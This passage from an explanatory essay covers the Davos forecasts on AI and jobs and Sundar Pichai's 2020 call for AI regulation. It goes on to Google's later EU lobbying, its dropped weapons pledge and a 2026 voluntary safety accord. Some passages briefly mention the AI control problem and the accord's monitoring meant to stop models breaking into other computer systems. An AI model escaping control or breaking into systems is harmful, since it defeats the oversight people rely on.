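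Newspapers treated the 5.1 million job losses as a count of people whom robots would replace, as in Dawn's headline *Robots to make 5m jobless by 2020*. But only 7% of the respondents rated AI as a top driver of change and 9% chose robotics and autonomous transport, compared with 44% for flexible work and other changes in the nature of work. The World Economic Forum's *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016) attributed the losses to "redundancy, automation or disintermediation", the last of which means cutting out middlemen. The losses were also small, equal to roughly a quarter of one per cent of the about two billion workers in the 15 economies.

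Executives at Davos mostly responded to the forecast with optimism. Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook said that technology could create more jobs than it destroyed, according to International Business Times (2016). Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, expected a surplus but asked how evenly it would be spread. The World Economic Forum (2016) noted on its live blog that panellists at a session called "A World Without Work?" discussed a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they have a job. A critic in The Conversation thought the debate attributed too much to technology. The United States, Japan and Germany use similar machines under quite different laws and institutions, so the machines alone can't determine what happens to workers.

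Employment before the pandemic gave little support to the Forum's net forecast. The Forum had expected gains in only five of the 15 economies, including the United States and Britain. Employment did rise in the United States, where unemployment was 3.5% in February 2020, close to its lowest in fifty years. But the Forum had expected Germany and Japan to lose jobs, and between 2015 and 2019 employment rose by about two million in Germany and three million in Japan. Automation may still have removed jobs in both countries, since national totals cannot show how many there would have been without it, but other causes outweighed any such losses.

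The Forum changed its survey for the 2018 edition. The World Economic Forum's *Preparing the Future Workforce* (2018) explains that the new edition drew on lessons from the first. The headline result changed from a loss of jobs to a large gain.

| Edition | Period | Jobs lost (millions) | Jobs created (millions) | Net change (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2015–2020 | 7.1 | 2.0 | −5.1 |
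| 2018 | 2018–2022 | 75 | 133 | +58 |
| 2020 | 2020–2025 | 85 | 97 | +12 |
| 2023 | 2023–2027 | 83 | 69 | −14 |
| 2025 | 2025–2030 | 92 | 170 | +78 |

The editions in this table cover different countries and count different things, so the table does not show one forecast changing over time. In 2018 the surveyed companies expected to lose 0.98 million jobs and add 1.74 million, and the Forum scaled these numbers up to large companies in general. The 2018 and 2020 totals concern work moving between people and machines, while the 2025 total also includes jobs that come from ageing populations and the green transition. Of the 170 million new jobs in the 2025 edition, employers attributed only 11 million to AI and information processing, which they also expected to remove 9 million. Even allowing for these differences, the net figure is of little use for planning because it changes sign three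 times in five editions.

### From replacing workers to "augmenting" them, 2017 to 2019

By January 2017 the official sessions had moved from whether machines would take jobs to how companies should design the machines. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) addressed how industry leaders could build principles and technical standards into their products. The Forum's press release from the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Designed to Augment Human Ability and Opportunity* (2017), stated one overriding principle, that technology "must augment, not replace" what people can do.

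The distinction between augmenting workers and replacing them can be hard to apply. If software lets one accountant do the work of five, it augments that accountant, but the employer may then dismiss the other four.

Fortune (2017) reported that the consultancy McKinsey hosted a breakfast on AI that week with DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. McKinsey had just published research that supported the new emphasis. It found that existing technology could in principle automate about half of the activities people are paid to do, but could fully automate fewer than 5% of occupations. The first figure resembles the Oxford 47%, but it measures hours of work instead of jobs.

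Two years later Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for *The New York Times*, reported that executives in Davos talked on stage about "human-centered" AI and the need to retrain workers, but that in private many were racing to automate their companies to keep up with competitors. Mohit Joshi, the president of the technology services company Infosys, told him that clients who once wanted to cut their workforce by 5 or 10% now asked why they could not manage with 1% of their staff.

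Roose relied partly on unnamed sources, and Joshi had a reason to describe demand as strong because Infosys sells automation. Clients also may not achieve what they ask a supplier for. Still, the account is believable because the executives had an obvious reason to avoid saying such things in public, and it is a good reason not to treat the panels as a full record of what companies intended.

### The forecasts for the professions

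Moore's forecast about lawyers and doctors has not come true so far. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, jobs for lawyers rose from about 790,000 in 2016 to 865,000 in 2024, and jobs for physicians and surgeons rose from about 714,000 to 839,000. Frey and Osborne did better, with probabilities of 0.035 for lawyers and 0.0042 for physicians. But they were estimating something narrower, whether machines could take over all of a profession's tasks, and a profession can shrink a great deal without that happening.

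Moore was right about the kind of work AI would reach. Language models now summarise case files, draft contracts and write up doctors' notes. Licensing rules and demand for legal and medical help have so far kept the number of professionals growing.

The Oxford study looks weaker on the obstacles to automation. Frey and Osborne predicted that legal writing and truck driving would soon be automated, but that persuasion would not. Legal writing has gone largely as they expected. Driverless trucks did not begin regular commercial trips on public roads in Texas until 2025, and the United States still has around two million drivers of heavy trucks. Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4, when given a few personal details about its opponent, won 64% of the online debates in which one side was clearly more persuasive.

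"The Future of Employment" (2013) rated creative and technical jobs among the safest from automation. It put the probability of automation at 0.038 for writers, 0.042 for developers of software applications and 0.082 for graphic designers, and found that better-paid occupations were generally less exposed. In 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure to language models tended to rise with pay.

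Exposure to AI does not necessarily mean unemployment, and the evidence on jobs is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, who had discussed the future of work at Davos in 2016, studied American payroll records with two colleagues in 2025. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, using Danish records up to 2024, found almost no effect on pay or hours. Both studies measured the effects of weaker systems than those companies use in late 2026, so neither is a good guide to how large the effect will become.

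Zhang's worry about dependence drew less attention in 2016, but some evidence now supports it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of patients, compared with 28% before they began using it. The researchers compared two periods instead of running a controlled trial, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

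## Sundar Pichai's call for AI regulation in January 2020

When Sundar Pichai appeared at Davos on 24 January 2018, he spoke more about the benefits of AI than about rules for it. He called AI "probably the most important thing humanity has ever worked on" and thought it could help provide clean, cheap energy. According to the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018), he conceded that the risks were important and wanted countries to manage them together, on the scale of the Paris climate agreement. He also said countries "need to demilitarize AI".

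Google had already signed a contract with the Pentagon to analyse drone footage with AI. ITPro's *Google CEO says it's time to regulate AI* reports that after employees and privacy groups protested, the company decided not to renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. Pichai promised in them that Google would not build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Two years later he offered these principles as evidence that Google took the dangers seriously.

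### Three appearances in four days

Pichai called for AI regulation three times in January 2020, soon after he became chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while still running Google. He first did so in a *Financial Times* article dated Sunday 19 January. On Monday he spoke at Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels. *Partnering with Europe on responsible AI* (Bruegel, 2020) lists a keynote address followed by a conversation with Bruegel's director, Guntram Wolff. On Wednesday 22 January Schwab interviewed him at Davos. His best-known line, that there was "no question in my mind" that AI needs to be regulated, comes from the article and the Brussels speech.

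Pichai spoke weeks before the European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, was due to publish its plans for AI (BusinessLIVE, *Google CEO wants co-ordinated rules on artificial intelligence*, 2020). The US government had just issued guidelines meant to stop its agencies from overregulating AI, and had urged Europe to avoid aggressive regulation. Drozdiak (2020), in *A.I. needs to be regulated*, reported that Pichai called alignment between the US and Europe "critical".

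### What he proposed

Pichai thought that governments already had much of the law they needed. In the article he called the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a "strong foundation", and said that existing rules for medical devices were a good starting point for products such as AI-assisted heart monitors. The GDPR is demanding, and national authorities can fine companies up to 4% of their worldwide turnover for breaking it. The French authority fined Google €50 million in 2019. But the GDPR covers only personal data, so it does not set safety standards such as how reliably a driverless car must brake. Pichai accepted that governments would have to write new rules for newer areas like driverless cars.

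Pichai wanted all these rules to be "proportionate", weighing possible harms against social opportunities. This differs slightly from risk-based regulation, in which strictness depends on how much harm a use could do. If two uses of AI are equally dangerous, Pichai's test allows lighter rules for the more beneficial one. In Brussels he said the balance mattered most where a use is both "high risk and high value". His test requires someone to estimate a new product's benefits, and the company that sells it will usually have the best data and the strongest reason to be optimistic.

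His last request was for countries to agree on core values and align their rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google's Sundar Pichai is the latest tech titan to embrace regulation* (2020) identified this as one of his priorities, since Google would otherwise face a patchwork of laws. A common standard would also stop companies from moving risky work to the most permissive country, unless governments agreed on a very low standard.

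The article proposes no regulator, licences or penalties, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that critics panned it for being short on specifics. Even a short newspaper article could have said who should enforce the rules. Google had been more specific a year earlier, when its *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance* listed five areas where governments should clarify what they expected, including safety, liability and how to judge fairness. MeriTalk's *Google Calls for Flexible Government Regulations on AI* reported that Google also said in the paper that self-regulation and "co-regulatory approaches" would work best "in the vast majority of instances". Pichai's tone in 2020 was therefore new, but he continued Google's reliance on existing, sector-by-sector rules.

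He also left out the control problem, which Russell had raised with Davos audiences. The article's examples of danger are deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) and "nefarious uses of facial recognition", both cases of people misusing machines that work as designed. Pichai came closest to the control problem in his interview with Schwab, where, Verdict reported, he said that AI must preserve "human agency" and be "ultimately accountable to people". He did not say how people could ensure this if a machine were more capable than they were.

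### Climate change and "the biggest risk"

Pichai told Schwab that AI was "no different from climate", because no country or group of countries could make it safe alone. He expected governments to converge, as they had in the Paris Agreement, since they all share the consequences.

Some dangers from AI cross borders, much as carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it is emitted. A deepfake made in one country can mislead voters in another. Police use of facial recognition is a more local danger, because a city that bans it protects people on its streets whatever other cities do. The comparison with carbon dioxide best fits the danger Pichai left out, which is that a machine nobody can control could do harm far from the country that built it.

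The Paris Agreement was a modest model for a global AI framework, since each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States had also given formal notice of withdrawal two months before Pichai spoke. A global framework for AI now looks less likely than he hoped. At a summit in India in February 2026, President Donald Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued for rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

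Pichai's second, less discussed claim at Davos was that the biggest risk with AI "may be failing to work on it", because the technology could affect billions of people (Harris, 2020, *This is the biggest risk we face with AI*). He had ended his article with a similar point. The Next Web's *Sundar Pichai offers a cryptic warning against over-regulating AI* (2020) replied that endangering billions of lives was a bigger risk than failing to improve them.

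Pichai's claim has some merit, because if software can find breast cancers that doctors miss, a year's delay will lead to deaths that nobody will record as AI accidents. But he was comparing AI with no AI, and the Commission was not proposing to stop its development. Legislators had to decide whether a particular safeguard would prevent more harm than the resulting delay would cause, and his claim doesn't help with that decision. The worst outcomes Russell described would also be irreversible, whereas delayed benefits usually still arrive.

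### The facial recognition moratorium

In Brussels, Pichai also had to respond to a leaked draft of the Commission's white paper, a document setting out policy ideas before any law. In the 18-page draft, officials raised the possibility of a moratorium on facial recognition in public places. According to the text quoted in Eurasia Review's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI 'White Paper'*, it would have bound public and private bodies for a fixed period, "e.g. 3–5 years", while experts found a sound way to assess the technology's effects. Silicon UK's *EU Proposes Five-Year Ban On Facial Recognition Technology* reported that security projects and research could have been exempt. Samsel (2020), in *European Union Contemplates Banning Facial Recognition For Three To Five Years*, noted that the officials themselves called a ban a "far-reaching measure" that might stifle development.

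A Reuters story in The Japan Times said that Pichai backed the plan, but he was only open to a moratorium and did not campaign for one. He wanted governments to deal with facial recognition sooner rather than later, said that "maybe there's a waiting period", and left it to them to "chart the course".

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, opposed a ban on facial recognition. He said that charities used the technology to find missing children, and that a ban would be a "meat cleaver" where a scalpel would do. He also argued that the only way to improve a technology is to use it. Finding missing children is a good reason for an exception, and the draft already allowed some exceptions. Wider use might help engineers correct the technology's mistakes, but it would not address the fear of mass surveillance, which more accurate cameras would make worse.

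Both men's positions suited their companies. Microsoft was selling facial recognition technology. Google had said the month before that its cloud business was not offering general-purpose facial recognition while it worked out safeguards, so a pause would have had little effect on the company.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said Pichai was "right to back a temporary ban" and asked the United States to halt police use of facial recognition at once. Its lawyer Neema Singh Guliani cited Clearview AI, a start-up that *The New York Times* had just revealed was helping police to identify strangers from a huge database of online photographs. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* reported that its customers included 600 law enforcement agencies. Guliani argued that such companies would not wait for regulation, and Clearview's success supports her. Google had chosen not to release a tool of this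 kind, but Clearview, a less cautious company, sold one anyway.

The Commission dropped the moratorium from the final white paper of 19 February 2020. The law firm Mayer Brown (2020) linked the change to objections that followed the leak. Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* recorded the anger of digital rights campaigners, who wanted the EU to prevent mass surveillance before its effects were fully understood. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bars police from using live facial recognition in public places except for listed purposes, such as searching for missing people. It also bars companies from building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, as Clearview had done. These restrictions are closer to Smith's "scalpel" approach than to the moratorium, although they have no end date.

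### Rules on whose terms?

Other executives at Davos also called for AI regulation. CIO Dive reported that Smith told the meeting the world "should not wait for the technology to mature" before regulating it, and that Ginni Rometty, the head of IBM, launched a policy group with a plan for "precision regulation". IBM's plan was more concrete than Pichai's article. According to the parts reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *IBM calls for precision regulation on AI*, each company would appoint a senior official for AI, disclose when it was using AI, and face different rules for different risks. Brody and Carville (2020) reported in *The next frontier in tech policy* that IBM also wanted businesses to help governments write rules against bias.

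Reporters were suspicious of the executives' enthusiasm for regulation. *Tech CEOs in Davos dodge issues by warning audiences about AI*, a Bloomberg story in the South China Morning Post, recalled that two years earlier the industry had come to Davos to repent over election interference, misinformation and tax avoidance. Now its leaders wanted governments to regulate AI rather than tech companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that executives had accepted that some rules were coming and were embracing regulation "as long as the rules are written on their terms". It added that companies gain if their rivals have to follow the same ethical guidelines.

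The Next Web went further and said Pichai wanted governments to regulate his competitors' AI and leave his alone. This fits facial recognition, which other companies were selling while Google held back, but not the rest of Pichai's article. He asked for new rules on self-driving cars, and Alphabet owned Waymo, which was already carrying passengers. He also mentioned medical AI, which Google was working on.

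Google argued that regulators needed its help. Pichai said in Brussels that companies like his should have a say, according to Malay Mail (2020), and that "going it alone won't work for anyone". He offered officials Google's expertise and testing tools. The offer was reasonable because few people outside such companies knew how their systems worked. But officials can use a company's evidence without letting it choose the rules, and the article doesn't say how they should do this.

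### What Google asked for in Brussels

In its final white paper, the Commission invited comments on a plan to regulate high-risk uses of AI in sectors such as healthcare, transport and energy. Google submitted a 45-page response in May 2020. Foo reported for Reuters that the company wanted the EU to rely on existing laws and build on them with practical rules only where it could identify gaps. Google also asked the Commission to keep the existing liability rules, which decide who pays when a product does harm, and opposed some mandatory requirements for training data.

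Google's *Responding to the European Commission's AI white paper* supported the Commission's risk-based approach but asked for a more "carefully nuanced" definition of high risk. Google preferred extending existing safety reviews to AI over creating new pre-release checks. It suggested that companies could follow official guidance to assess their own systems where no existing regulation clearly applied, which it thought would probably be rare.

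Most of this agrees with Pichai's *Financial Times* article, in which he wrote that governments need not start from scratch. The self-assessment is harder to reconcile with the article, because he also wrote that companies could not leave market forces to decide how people used AI. A company that checks its own product is still under commercial pressure to release it.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It would ban a few uses, regulate high-risk ones strictly and leave most others alone. ChatGPT then exposed a problem with any law that regulates AI by its use. The same model can write a poem or help an employer choose whom to hire, so its maker may not know which rules apply. If the law covers only the final use, most of the duties fall on the employer, even though the maker knows far more about the model.

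Google wanted regulation to stay focused on how AI is used. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, obtained the company's position papers from the Swedish government. Its *Byte by byte* (2023) shows that in September 2023 Google wanted the Act to cover only "the most capable foundation models", the general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, and only when somebody deployed them for a high-risk purpose. Google also opposed a duty to disclose copyrighted training material and wanted transparency rules limited to deepfakes, which would have left out most chatbot text.

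The group also counted ten meetings on AI that Google reported with European commissioners and their staff in 2023, against twelve for all civil society organisations together. An earlier report, Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), blamed pressure from large technology companies for the EU's delay in regulating general-purpose AI. The position papers are better evidence because they record what Google asked for, whereas the meeting counts show that it had access but not that it changed anyone's mind. The group also set out to show that corporate influence was harmful.

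Lobbying for narrow rules is consistent with Pichai's article, which asked for proportionate ones. Opposing disclosure is less consistent with it, because he listed explainability and accountability among the things that good regulation should consider. Google did not get everything it wanted. The Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, among other duties, and allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses. The result was closer to Google's request on liability, where the Commission dropped a separate law on compensation for harm caused by AI, although the EU extended its general product liability rules to software.

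### The principles and the code

Pichai's article cited Google's AI principles, including its refusal to support mass surveillance. On 4 February 2025 the company removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance. *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), an AFP story in Fortune, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and his colleague James Manyika explained the change by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The new text still mentions human rights. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called that mention "almost meaningless" because Google had replaced a statement of what it would not build with a commitment to make efforts.

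This is the clearest departure from what Pichai wrote in 2020. It also supports his main argument that a company's own guidance was not enough, since no law stopped Google from withdrawing its promise in a day.

Google took longer to decide whether to take part in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary and helps companies meet their existing duties under the AI Act. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint that technology companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* says that Google had cast doubt on whether it would take part.

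MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported that Google eventually signed the code in full. Meta refused to sign. Kroet (2025) wrote that Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, still worried that the AI Act and the code could slow AI in Europe. The signature fits Pichai's promise to be an "engaged partner" to regulators, since a company can accept a rule while complaining about it.

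### A regulator at last, and a voluntary accord

Google has since gone further in the United States. In May 2026 it agreed to let a government centre examine its models before their release, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). A month later Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a regulator, which Pichai had not done in 2020. The industry would fund the regulator and a federal agency would supervise it. It could enforce binding rules on companies that build the most advanced models, and outside auditors would examine each company every year.

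Some details favour the companies. Industry representatives would sit on the board with independent directors, the audit reports would be confidential, and a company could respond to the findings before the auditors finished their report. Google still thinks the government can mostly rely on existing law, amended where necessary, for everyday uses of AI. It also repeats that the greatest risk would be missing out on the benefits. Its proposed standards mainly address cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so they concern how people might use a model more than whether anyone can control it.

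On 29 September 2026, Pichai and the leaders of five other companies joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and report to an independent board committee. The monitoring is meant to cover "alignment" and ensure that models do not break into other computer systems, so the accord addresses the control problem more directly than Pichai did in 2020.

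But the accord is voluntary, so a company can drop its measures, as Google dropped its pledge on weapons. Trump called it "morally binding" and "all self-regulating", according to IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). It creates no regulator and no standards that a court could enforce. Pichai said that the president had "asked us as an industry to step up". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety, and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law.
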